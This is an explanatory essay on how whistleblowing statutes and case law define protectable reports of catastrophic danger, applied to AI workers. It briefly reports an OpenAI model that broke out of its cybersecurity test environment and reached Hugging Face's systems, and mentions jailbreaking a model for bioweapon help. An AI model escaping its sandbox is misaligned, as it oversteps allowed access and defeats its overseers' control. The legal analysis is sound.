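# How Whistleblowing Law Defines a Credible Risk of Catastrophe

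## Why extreme risks fit badly into whistleblowing law

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it inside an organisation, usually as an employee. Whistleblowing laws forbid employers to retaliate against people for such reports, for example by dismissing, demoting or threatening them. A worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue the employer or complain to a government agency, and may win money or the old job back. The laws developed around a simple case, in which an employee notices that the company is breaking the law and tells the authorities. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, the usual justification is that the public's interest in enforcing its laws outweighs a small interference with freedom of contract.

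*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an estimate that whistleblowers bring 40 per cent of fraud to light, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. In a fraud case, there is a rule that the employer either broke or did not, but a warning of extreme harm often involves no such rule. A worker who fears that a product could help a terrorist make a pandemic virus is describing something that has not happened, probably will not happen, and may involve no breach of law until it does. A few recent statutes on advanced AI protect warnings of "catastrophic risk" by name, and their drafters had to specify how severe and how likely the harm must be, and how well founded the worker's fear must be.

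### The parts of a statute and the steps of a claim

A whistleblowing statute specifies who may report, about what, to whom and in what state of mind, and what remedy they have if their employer retaliates. The subject matter a report may concern is the statute's disclosure category. The recipient, who may be a manager, a regulator, a legislator or sometimes the press, is the reporting channel. A report that meets the statute's conditions is a protected disclosure.

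American federal whistleblower law varies by industry. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a summary by the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, lists some of the differences. A worker has 30 days to file a retaliation claim under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act bans retaliation but gives victims no way to seek relief. Technology workers have no dedicated federal whistleblower statute.

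To win a claim, a federal employee must show four things by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely than not. According to the National Law Review, she must show that she made a protected disclosure, that the employer then took, threatened or withheld a personnel action, that the officials responsible knew of the disclosure, and that the disclosure was a contributing factor in what they did. The burden then shifts to the employer, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much heavier standard, that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

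Securities law uses the same two-stage scheme, and its wording has kept one case in the courts for years. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) that he did not have to prove retaliatory intent. In February 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, threw out the verdict in his favor because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The appeals court required a factor that had actually helped to cause the decision. Murray lost a $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In his petition, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), he counted eight circuits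 that use the looser definition, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025).

Murray's complaint concerned a specific law, since securities rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. But if a worker's warning falls outside the disclosures a statute protects, her employer can admit that it fired her for the warning and still win under that statute. Judge-made law in many states also bars firings that violate a clear public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that even a worker with a lawyer can rarely predict how a court will apply that law.

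### A danger that breaks no law

Many disclosure categories are violation categories, which cover only breaches of law or regulation. California's general whistleblowing statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, has a violation category. This matters for AI because most companies that build the leading American models have their headquarters in the state. A danger category covers a danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. Federal employees have one for a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and railroad workers also have a danger category.

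The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a safety tester who finds that a new AI model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting to get around its safeguards), will give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and she wants to tell the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect her unless the release broke a law or regulation.

Workers often cannot tell whether the conduct they want to report is illegal. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose own evaluation finds that a model can plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to beat and misrepresents the results in public. An enterprising prosecutor might be able to convict the company under a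 broad criminal statute after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. If the law protects only reports of legal violations, an employee who knows about the model has to risk her job on a guess about criminal law.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. The break-in itself may well have been unlawful, but the uncertainty is about the period before it, when a warning would have been useful.

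Broad categories of danger can also protect harmful disclosures, however. The Institute for Law & AI concedes that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies steal secrets by poaching each other's staff, and might spread knowledge of dangerous capabilities to people who would use it. It proposes keeping the subject matter broad but narrowing the reporting channel, so that the law protects a report to a designated government office but not a leak to a competitor. Existing trade secret law offers less protection, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers only for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law.

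A draft of California's report on frontier AI seemed to suggest a different standard, under which workers could report risky conduct that breached their company's own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would give companies a reason to write weak policies. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), still uses a release that breaches company policy as its example of risky but lawful conduct, and suggests that legislators consider protecting "a broader range of activities".

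### The Right to Warn letter

AI workers had raised the problem a year earlier. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

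On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked companies to make four commitments. They would not forbid criticism over risk by contract or withhold earned equity from critics. They would set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support open criticism, while remaining free to protect trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

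The signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient" because those protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they had in mind were not yet regulated. This was true of California's general whistleblower statute, but not of all American law. Federal employees and railroad workers were already protected when they reported certain dangers, even when no law was broken, though those protections didn't help anyone at OpenAI.

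The letter wanted workers to be free to report "risk-related concerns", and its examples of risk range from entrenched inequality to human extinction. A company could adopt that phrase as a promise, but a court would have great difficulty applying it as a rule, because the letter sets no minimum size or likelihood for the risk and no standard for the worker's belief.

### Five choices for the drafter

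A legislature that wants to protect warnings of extreme harm, but not every complaint about a product, can create a catastrophic-risk category limited to extremely large harms. The drafter must decide how large, how probable, and how soon the harm must be, by what routes it may arise, and how much the employer must contribute to it. California's AI law of 2025 combines these decisions in one definition. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, by certain listed routes.

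A drafter can easily set a numerical threshold for the size of the harm, but the worker has to judge, before anything has happened, whether the harm she fears would exceed it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the California law, warns that novel and probabilistic risks make the exact harm extremely difficult to determine. The tester in the bioweapon example knows that the model gives good instructions, but the death toll depends on who follows them, where, and how quickly doctors notice.

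When a law lists the routes to catastrophe it covers, companies and staff know what to look out for, but the law leaves out any harm that nobody thought to list. An earlier draft of California's law named four routes. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that this draft would probably not have protected a worker whose tests showed a model giving expert guidance on conventional explosives and their use in terrorist attacks. Ganz and Koch recommend leaving the route unspecified, which seems right because AI keeps failing in ways its developers didn't expect.

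Older safety law deals mostly with immediate hazards. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses as a possible precedent, the Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a job that they reasonably feared would kill or seriously injure them. An AI researcher, by contrast, may be worried about the model after next. A statute that requires imminent danger would exclude her warning, but without any limit on how distant the danger can be, general unease about where the industry is heading would qualify. Bullock and Arnold expect the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which the main federal AI bill borrows, to exclude "highly speculative future harms".

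An employer's contribution to a disaster is harder to establish when its AI model helps a stranger build a weapon than when its chemical tank leaks. The developer can argue that the stranger who built and used the weapon caused the deaths, or that a rival's model would have helped just as much. A law that uses the word "cause" leaves room for that defence. "Materially contribute" weakens the defence, but a court must then decide how much help is material.

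### Why probability is the hardest

Drafters mostly describe probability with an adjective such as "substantial" or "material". Bullock and Arnold observe that existing danger categories depend on how serious and how likely the risk is, but none of the statutes they quote gives a figure for likelihood.

The probability of an AI-assisted pandemic would be hard to estimate because there are no past cases to count, as there are with brake failures in cars. Nuclear regulators can at least use calculated frequencies. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, reactor designs must be shown to have an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. The same paper argues that the science does not yet allow a full safety case for AI models much more advanced than those of 2025. Experts disagree on the probability of severe harm from AI, as Bommasani and colleagues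 acknowledge, so a worker may struggle to prove that a danger is "substantial and specific".

An accurate warning of an unlikely disaster will usually look wrong in hindsight. If a worker correctly reports a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, nothing happens 49 times out of 50. Given twenty equally accurate reports, each about a separate danger, the chance that no disaster follows any of them is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. A judge looking back would probably see twenty false alarms. The record looks the same if the employer quietly fixes a fault after the warning.

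An unlikely harm can still be a serious danger. A 2 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths comes to 200 expected deaths, while an 80 per cent chance of 60 deaths comes to 48. A law that required the harm to be more likely than not would protect a worker who reported the smaller danger but not one who reported the larger.

One proposal, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* takes from a 2025 paper by H. Wu, would protect a worker who reasonably believes that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. She would no longer need to say how likely the catastrophe is. But the test sets no minimum for the reduction. A worker could reasonably believe that almost any disclosure about a powerful model would lower the probability a little, so the employers' objection about trade secrets would again apply in full.

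### What the worker must believe

A statute also has to specify how well founded a whistleblower's fear must be. The bioweapon tester, for example, may have seen her own results but not another team's plan to block such requests.

The most lenient test is honest belief. A whistleblower passes if she sincerely thinks the danger exists, even if she has no good reason to think so.

Some laws require good faith, which adds an inquiry into motive. If the tester has just missed a promotion and dislikes her manager, the employer can use that against her, even though her results are the same. Ganz and Koch want statutes to protect reports regardless of motive, because employers frequently use mixed motives to defeat valid claims. But "good faith" doesn't always refer to motive, and elsewhere it means only honesty. Ganz and Koch themselves set out a test of reasonable belief that doesn't consider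 motive, then later call it a "good faith requirement".

A reasonable belief test depends on the reporter's grounds rather than her character. Under Ganz and Koch's definition, a belief is reasonable if a reasonable individual with similar expertise in equivalent circumstances would share it. The tester can therefore meet the standard even if she turns out to be wrong. Not having seen the plan does not disqualify her, because the imagined colleague has not seen it either. This test is usually stricter than good faith, since a sincere colleague with no data would fail it, but it would protect an expert with good data who reports out of spite and so fails a good faith test.

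Expert disagreement makes it hard to meet a standard based on what a reasonable peer "would" believe. If half of the tester's peers would be unconcerned by her results, it is doubtful that a reasonable peer would share her belief, though one certainly could. Using "could" in the law protects a respectable minority. The choice of peer matters too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic catastrophic-risk concepts, and familiarity with them strongly predicted how much risk a respondent saw. The tester's belief may therefore look ordinary to safety specialists but eccentric to machine-learning researchers in general.

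The strictest test requires proof that the danger is real. Hardly any worker with partial information could meet it, since the employer holds the rest, and it is not obvious what would prove a 2 per cent risk. The federal employees' statute requires only a reasonable belief that the disclosure is evidence of a danger. The railroad statute is less clear. Bullock and Arnold quote it as covering a worker who reports, "in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". An employer could argue that "in good faith" applies only to the reporting and that the hazard must actually exist.

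A catastrophic-risk category makes even reasonable belief harder to establish, because the whistleblower must reasonably believe that every element of the definition is met. The tester can show good reason to believe that the model would help an attacker, but her test results don't establish whether she has good reason to believe that the attack would kill more than fifty people.

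## Danger reports by United States federal employees

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 forbade agencies to punish an employee for disclosing information that she reasonably believed was evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The phrase is now in section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the United States Code, which also protects reports of violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds and abuse of authority. Legislatures have since copied the phrase into other laws.

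The phrase "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" sets no harm threshold and gives no figure for probability. The Senate committee that reported the 1978 bill instead gave two examples, which appear in Judges Prost and Mayer's opinions in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). The law would not protect an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained in general terms that the agency was doing too little for the environment. It would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate. Inadequate cooling may hurt nobody until something else goes wrong, and the committee did not require the engineer to show that a meltdown was likely.

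Congress has amended the law several times without changing the phrase. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 made cases easier for employees to win by introducing the contributing-factor test and the heavy burden of proof that the agency must then meet. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 mostly undid court rulings that had narrowed the law. Neither Act defined "substantial" or "specific", which left the definitions to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member agency that hears federal employees' appeals, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most of the Board's decisions.

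### What a disinterested observer could conclude

The test for reasonable belief comes from a dispute about college courses at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. John White, an employee there, dealt with the colleges that taught them. In 1992 the Air Force imposed new quality standards on the colleges. White said at a meeting that some of the standards were too burdensome and would seriously reduce the courses on offer, and his superiors moved him to a lower-graded job for 120 days at the same pay.

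The Board sided with White because he knew the programme well and colleagues in similar jobs shared his belief that he had exposed gross mismanagement. In *Lachance v. White*, the Federal Circuit reversed that decision (Mayer, 1999). Mayer wrote that the colleagues' agreement was relevant, but that the Board had to examine the evidence itself. It had to ask whether a "disinterested observer", given the main facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out, could reasonably conclude that they showed gross mismanagement.

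Judges apply the same test to reports of danger, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 2012. Because the test uses the word "could", an employee does not lose merely because another sensible observer would disagree with her. But her belief is also judged against facts she could easily have found and didn't. Suppose the tester who found that an AI model helps with bioweapons could have opened a shared document and learned that another team planned to block such requests. A court would judge her belief as if she had read the document.

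Mayer made the test harder to meet in two further ways. He told the Board to presume that officials had acted properly unless it saw "irrefragable proof" that they hadn't, meaning proof that nobody could refute. He also expected it to consider the employee's personal bias or self-interest. Under changes Congress made in 2012, substantial evidence is enough to rebut the presumption, and an employee's motive does not exclude her disclosure from protection.

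### The Park Police chief

Teresa Chambers became chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols parks, monuments and parkways in the Washington area, in February 2002. The administration wanted the force to devote more of its effort to protecting the capital from terrorists, and in 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek a larger budget for the force. Chambers told a Washington Post reporter that she did not have enough officers and that the public was less safe as a result. The article came out on 2 December 2003. The same day, she sent similar warnings to an aide on the House subcommittee that handled the force's budget.

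That evening her supervisor, Donald Murphy, barred her from giving interviews without clearance. Three days later he put her on leave, and on 17 December he proposed to fire her on six charges of misconduct. The Department of the Interior fired her in July 2004.

The Board upheld the dismissal in 2006, over one dissent. It treated her remarks as a policy disagreement and applied a rule from a later decision in White's case. The rule protects such a disagreement only if the policy's legitimacy "is not debatable among reasonable people", and hardly any budget decision is so clearly illegitimate.

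In 2008, the Federal Circuit held that the Board had wrongly applied a rule for gross mismanagement, which is a separate category. Judge Prost wrote for the court, and Judge Mayer, who dissented in part, agreed on this point. An employee may report a substantial and specific danger even if it results from a lawful policy that officials have carefully considered. Prost acknowledged that dangers and policy choices are hard to separate in police work, because any decision about where to spend a limited police budget leaves some risk uncovered. Similarly, under the 2012 Act, a communication about a lawful policy decision counts as a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals such a danger or one of the other listed wrongs.

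So a chief who says only that her budget is too small has no protection, but she may have it if she describes what the small budget is doing to people. Prost listed three factors for deciding whether the danger she describes is substantial and specific enough:

1. How likely is the harm? A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should get no protection.
2. When might it happen? Harm in the near future counts "much more" than harm in the distant future.
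3. What would the consequences be?

The first two factors help determine whether the danger is specific, and the third helps determine whether it is substantial. Prost also quoted an older Board ruling that denied protection to reports of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" involving no particular person, place or thing.

Mayer saw no need to send the case back. He contrasted Chambers with a designer of body armour who had told the Army that real mines greatly exceeded the threat his designs had to withstand. The designer had identified a direct danger to the soldiers who would wear the armour, but Mayer thought Chambers was worried about "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors".

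The Board ruled against Chambers again in 2009, though its two sitting members disagreed on the reasons. She appealed again, and the Federal Circuit held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (Dyk, 2010) that the law protected at least one of her statements, about traffic accidents on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway. She had named the place, the cause (two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four) and the result, and the harm "had already occurred". Her expertise in public safety and Murphy's concession that police staffing could affect traffic safety helped make her belief reasonable. The Department had based one of its charges on a single list of her remarks that included this one, so the whole charge failed.

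Dyk left the rest to the Board. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the last decision in the case, the members went through her other statements one at a time. Together the two rulings came out like this:

| What Chambers said | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents have increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often has two officers instead of four | Yes | The harm had already happened, and she gave its cause |
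| Drug dealers are taking over smaller parks while officers guard monuments | Yes | The harm had already happened, and she gave its cause |
| Officers on the George Washington Parkway have let drunk drivers go, because an arrest would take two officers off the street | Yes | The danger already existed |
| Officers work 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | No | She gave no example of a serious effect on safety |
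| She fears that a visitor or employee will come to harm | No | Too vague |
| The staffing crisis will "almost surely" lead to a death or the loss of a national monument | No | Too speculative |

The Board found most of Chambers's statements about ordinary policing problems protected, but none of those about the worst outcomes. It objected that she had given no information by which anyone could judge her prediction of an attack on a monument, not that such an attack was too unlikely. The members wrote that there might well be a staffing level below which a chief could reasonably predict harm, but that nothing in her statements indicated she believed the force had reached it. A staffing study, or even a figure with reasons given for it, might have changed the result.

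The Department could still defend the firing by proving that it would have fired Chambers anyway, but its evidence was far too weak. Murphy had asked for disciplinary papers on the day the article appeared. The charges unrelated to Chambers's conversations with the reporter and the aide concerned events three to six months old, and nobody had been preparing to discipline her for them. In January 2011 the Board ordered the Department to reinstate her with back pay and interest, six and a half years after it had dismissed her.

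### The air marshal

Robert MacLean warned of a much larger harm. In 2003 he was an air marshal, an armed officer who travels on passenger flights to stop hijackers. According to the New York Times, he received a secret briefing about a terrorist threat to long-distance flights, involving weapons hidden in cameras and children's toys. Two days later, to save money, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sent him a text message cancelling all assignments that required an overnight stay.

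MacLean told Democracy Now! that he first called his office, where a supervisor said the money had run out, and then called the Inspector General's hotline. After that he went to a reporter at MSNBC. The TSA dropped the plan. The ABA Journal's *Fired air marshal can seek whistleblower protection for revealing security cuts* reports that the agency fired him three years after the leak.

Section 2302(b)(8) does not protect a public disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law". The government relied on this exception because the TSA's regulations forbade employees to release "sensitive security information". SCOTUSblog's *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute* (2015) explains that the government did not argue that MacLean had been wrong about the danger.

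The Supreme Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two on 21 January 2015. Chief Justice Roberts held that a regulation is not a "law" for the purposes of the exception. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same statute, so it presumably meant something narrower by "law" alone. All nine justices accepted this, but they split over the government's fallback argument that the Act behind the regulations itself prohibited the disclosure. Roberts said the Act prohibited nothing and only authorised the TSA to make rules. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kennedy, dissented, arguing that Congress had required the agency to keep such information secret and that this was a clear enough prohibition.

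The Court did not decide whether cancelling the missions created a substantial and specific danger, or whether MacLean had reasonably believed that it did. FindLaw noted at the time that the Federal Circuit, though it ruled for him, had also left his belief for the Board to examine. Judge Wallach came closest to an answer in a short concurrence to the Federal Circuit's decision, *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013). Writing only for himself, he thought that the facts MacLean alleged, if proven, were "at the core" of what Congress meant to protect.

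The secrecy exception also doesn't apply to reports made to an Inspector General or to the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that investigates whistleblowers' complaints. MacLean could have given the hotline every detail of the plan without facing the argument that the government took to the Supreme Court. The Institute for Law & AI's proposal for AI workers would similarly protect reports on a broad range of subjects, but only through a narrow channel.

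### Grave harm and low probability

A 2 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths is worse in expectation (200 deaths) than an 80 per cent chance of 60 deaths (48), but it is doubtful that the *Chambers* factors would protect an employee who reported the 2 per cent risk.

The statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. Prost tied "substantial" to severity and "specific" to likelihood, so a higher death toll makes a danger more substantial but no more specific. A report of an improbable disaster would therefore fail however many people might die. An enormous toll also gives a report no advantage under "substantial", because ordinary injuries already meet that requirement. In a later case about hospital security, the Merit Systems Protection Board found it enough that patients might injure staff.

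Prost cited an earlier Federal Circuit ruling, *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), to support the view that the law does not protect reports of a danger "only potentially arising in the future." Dyk surveyed the cases that employees had won and found that each involved either harm that had already happened or detailed circumstances that made impending harm likely.

One case in Dyk's survey is hard to explain by likelihood alone, however. In *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2008), an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a proposed policy that would have put people without the right education and experience in charge of safety. The Federal Circuit held that her detailed account of the risks entitled her to a hearing, though she had not yet won her case. As Dyk describes it, the ruling did not depend on any accident. A similar complaint about the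 people who manage an agency's car fleet would probably have failed, because the possible harm would be much smaller.

The facts of MacLean's case, and Wallach's reaction to them, also suggest that severity can make up for some improbability. Investigators later concluded that the cuts would have lasted about two months, until the agency's next budget began. The chance that hijackers would strike an unguarded flight in that time was presumably small, even after the briefing. This reading also better explains both the Senate committee's reactor engineer and Prost's description of her list as factors that "guide" a decision, since judges usually weigh factors against each other. But no judge in these cases said outright that a grave enough harm excuses a low probability.

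Whether a danger counts as present depends largely on what the employee identifies as the danger. The Board found a danger that had "already occurred" in Chambers's case because it counted the drunk drivers whom the police had let go as the danger, rather than the crashes they might cause. Chambers had not mentioned any crashes on the George Washington Parkway, and most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone. By the same reasoning, a reactor with poor cooling is a present danger, and so is an unguarded flight during a hijacking alert.

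The AI tester would therefore do better to report that the model gives usable instructions today than to predict a pandemic. A colleague worried about the model after next could not do this, because she has no existing defect to report. The tester's employer could still reply that the instructions would cause harm only if a capable terrorist obtained them, followed them and succeeded, which is improbable.

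### The case for a demanding test, and against it

Mayer gave the main argument for a demanding test in *Lachance v. White*. He argued that policymakers are entitled to "loyal, professional service" from subordinates who "do not bear the burden of responsibility" for the outcome, and that the Board does not bear it either. If employees could turn any disagreement into a protected disclosure by mentioning safety, managers would have trouble settling contested questions.

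Chambers's case shows why this concern is serious. The House aide testified that Congress had already given the Park Police larger increases than the national parks as a whole, and wanted the force to fix its financial management before getting more. Officers assigned to the parkways can't also guard the monuments, so a chief who publicizes one risk may increase another. Mary Rose, a Board member who agreed in 2011 that the Department had failed to prove its case, still called the situation an anomaly. She knew of no similar case in which an administration had tolerated an agency head who publicly opposed its programme.

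Disclosure can also create danger, since announcing that overnight flights have no marshals informs hijackers as well as passengers. Roberts conceded that his ruling might leave secrets to the "idiosyncratic judgment" of individual TSA employees, but he thought fixing that was up to Congress or the president.

But Mayer's argument is weaker than it looks, because whistleblower protection leaves the decision with the manager. It does burden the manager, especially when the employee is as senior as Chambers was. Still, the Interior Department could have kept both its budget and its police chief. The law prevented it only from firing her for describing the budget's consequences.

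A demanding test also gives employees a stronger claim if they wait to report a danger. Chambers's strongest statement was about accidents that had already happened, and a chief who had warned of them before the first crash would have had a weaker claim. With traffic, waiting leads to a few more collisions. But a hijacking or a reactor meltdown may happen without smaller accidents first, so an employee who waits for proof of harm may not have it until the disaster happens.

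The arguments for a demanding test mostly support asking employees for evidence. The Board had good reason to want some basis for Chambers's prediction about the monuments, because otherwise nobody could tell an informed warning from a bid for a bigger budget. It is harder to justify refusing protection to an employee with good evidence of a small chance of catastrophe. Managers particularly need to hear from that employee, because they are unlikely to learn of such a danger from experience.

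## Nuclear safety reports

Nuclear regulators make companies analyse accidents that have never happened, so a nuclear worker can often tie a warning about an unlikely disaster to a written safety requirement. The main American law protecting these workers is section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act (42 U.S.C. § 5851). Congress added it in 1978, the same year it protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", but section 211's list of protected acts does not mention danger. Judges and Labor Department officials have therefore had to decide how far a law about violations covers hazards.

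### What section 211 protects

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, investigates complaints under section 211. The current text, in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, protects a worker who has:

- told the employer about an alleged violation of that Act or of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954
- refused to do something that either Act makes unlawful, after pointing out the illegality to the employer
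- testified about either Act before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding
- started a proceeding under either Act, or testified in one
- helped with such a proceeding or "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of either Act.

The first item is a violation category. A worker who alleges no violation usually has to rely on the catch-all at the end.

A worker does not have to prove the violation she alleges. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, set out the rules in *Williams v. Mason & Hanger Corp.* (2002), which involved nuclear weapons workers. According to the Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the Review Board held that a worker may raise a concern aloud or in writing, but it must relate to a particular practice, condition, directive or occurrence. She must reasonably believe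 that compliance with nuclear safety standards "is in question", but she does not have to cite a regulation. The Review Board also did not require proof that an accident would otherwise have happened, because that would defeat the Act's aim of reducing the risk of accidents.

The law still does not protect guesswork. In *Crosby v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), which arose under environmental whistleblower laws, an employee feared that a computer program nobody had started writing might contain a bug. The Secretary of Labor held that he could not reasonably believe the company was about to break the law, because he had made too many speculative assumptions about the chance of a bug and its consequences. The Secretary contrasted him with an engineer who had complained about instruments already installed at a nuclear plant. A similar distinction applied to Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief,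 who won on her description of patrol shortages but not on her prediction of an attack.

The 1978 text did not mention complaints to the employer. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits still protected such complaints in the mid-1980s, but the Fifth Circuit refused to in *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984). Under that ruling, a company could fire a worker for telling her boss about a problem if she had not yet told the regulator. Congress overrode the Fifth Circuit in 1992, according to the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Regulatory History* (1998).

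The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has a parallel rule in section 50.7 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 211 lets the worker recover her job and lost pay, while section 50.7 lets the NRC fine the company or act against its licence. The NRC maintains that it can do this even if the Department of Labor has not found retaliation. In 1986 it told a power company that the rule covers workers who report a problem only to their employer, and the NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* records this position. The text that the NRC (2011) published still allows employers to discipline a whistleblower for legitimate reasons.

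### "Definitively and specifically"

A catch-all clause about "the purposes" of nuclear law could cover almost any remark about safety, so judges looked for a way to exclude trivial ones. In *Bechtel Construction Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1995), the Eleventh Circuit protected Roy Nichols, a carpenter who had disagreed with his foreman about how to check tools for radioactive contamination and then gone to the foreman's supervisor. The court protected him because he had raised "particular, repeated concerns" about a procedure, and it added that general inquiries about safety would not be protected.

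The Sixth Circuit's *American Nuclear Resources, Inc. v. United States Department of Labor* (1998) made this distinction a rule, holding that a worker's acts "must implicate safety definitively and specifically" to qualify for protection. Gregory Sprague started work at a Michigan nuclear plant on 11 March 1992, helping to keep objects from falling into the reactor cavity. Eight days later, radiation protection (RP) staff waited too long before spraying the cavity walls, and radioactive particles contaminated him. He complained about "the stupid RP's", got upset with them during a two-hour radiation test and asked for a copy of the results. His supervisor, who found him rude and abrasive, decided that day to fire him.

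The court ruled against Sprague mainly because he had complained about a single incident and never alleged that his employer was ignoring safety procedures or running unacceptable risks. Among its other reasons, the court noted that follow-up tests had found no hazard and that Sprague's conduct had not led anyone to question the plant's procedures. This reason is harder to defend, because neither fact shows what he could reasonably have believed when he complained, and a company can make the second true by ignoring the complaint.

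Labor Department officials adopted the test, and the department's *SOX Digest* traces its later use in securities cases. In *Hoffman v. NextEra Energy* (2013), an assistant operations manager at a nuclear plant had raised concerns about staffing and maintenance. The Review Board agreed that eight of his alleged disclosures failed the test, but added in a footnote that the test might deserve reconsideration in another case.

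The Ninth Circuit's *David Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016) instead made the law stricter. Sanders was a maintenance manager at a nuclear plant in Richland, Washington. Employees there filed a "condition report" when someone might have broken a safety procedure, and a group of managers graded each report from Alpha, which required the most work, down to Delta. In October 2010, several contractors in Sanders's department finished their jobs without returning the badges that let them enter the plant unescorted. The managers graded that report Bravo. Two weeks later, the security department received a report about one missing badge, and management graded it Charlie. Sanders told the plant manager that this grade was too low and that he would "let it go as a Charlie" but did not agree with it. The company fired him the following April and said the reason was that he had improperly approved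 payments to the father of his grandchild.

The court held, by two votes to one, that section 211 did not protect his objection. Sanders had not discovered the missing badge, his employer already knew about it, and nothing suggested that a Charlie grade would leave the problem unfixed. The court found his "single expression of a difference of opinion" too remote from any "concrete, ongoing safety concern". Judge Graber dissented, pointing out that the statute does not require managers to neglect or conceal a problem before a worker may complain, and that the carpenter in *Bechtel* had also objected to how his employer was handling a known hazard. She thought the catch-all plainly covers a worker who insists on "a faster or more complete solution". The full court declined to rehear the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The next year, the Ninth Circuit (2017) rejected another claim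 based on the catch-all.

The result is easy to accept on its facts, since the dispute was a single disagreement about one badge and the company was dealing with the matter. But the same reasoning could deny protection to any worker who accepts the company's facts and thinks it is taking them too lightly. Suppose the AI tester's employer has logged her results on biological weapons and rated the risk "medium", while she argues for "high", and the rating might determine whether the company releases the model. Her case would be stronger than Sanders's, since she ran the tests herself. Under a law like section 211, the company could still reply that it knew about the hazard, had a process for it and heard only a difference of opinion, and careful records would make that defence easier.

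### What makes an accident credible

Nuclear engineers use the word "credible" to describe accidents. An applicant for a reactor licence must show that the plant could withstand a set of design-basis accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, without releasing dangerous amounts of radiation. Under the NRC's siting rules, applicants assume a release at least as hazardous as one from "any accident considered credible". Beyond-design-basis accidents are possible, but engineers have judged them too unlikely for the design to cover fully. The cut-off may be a probability, such as one in a million per year, or a judgement.

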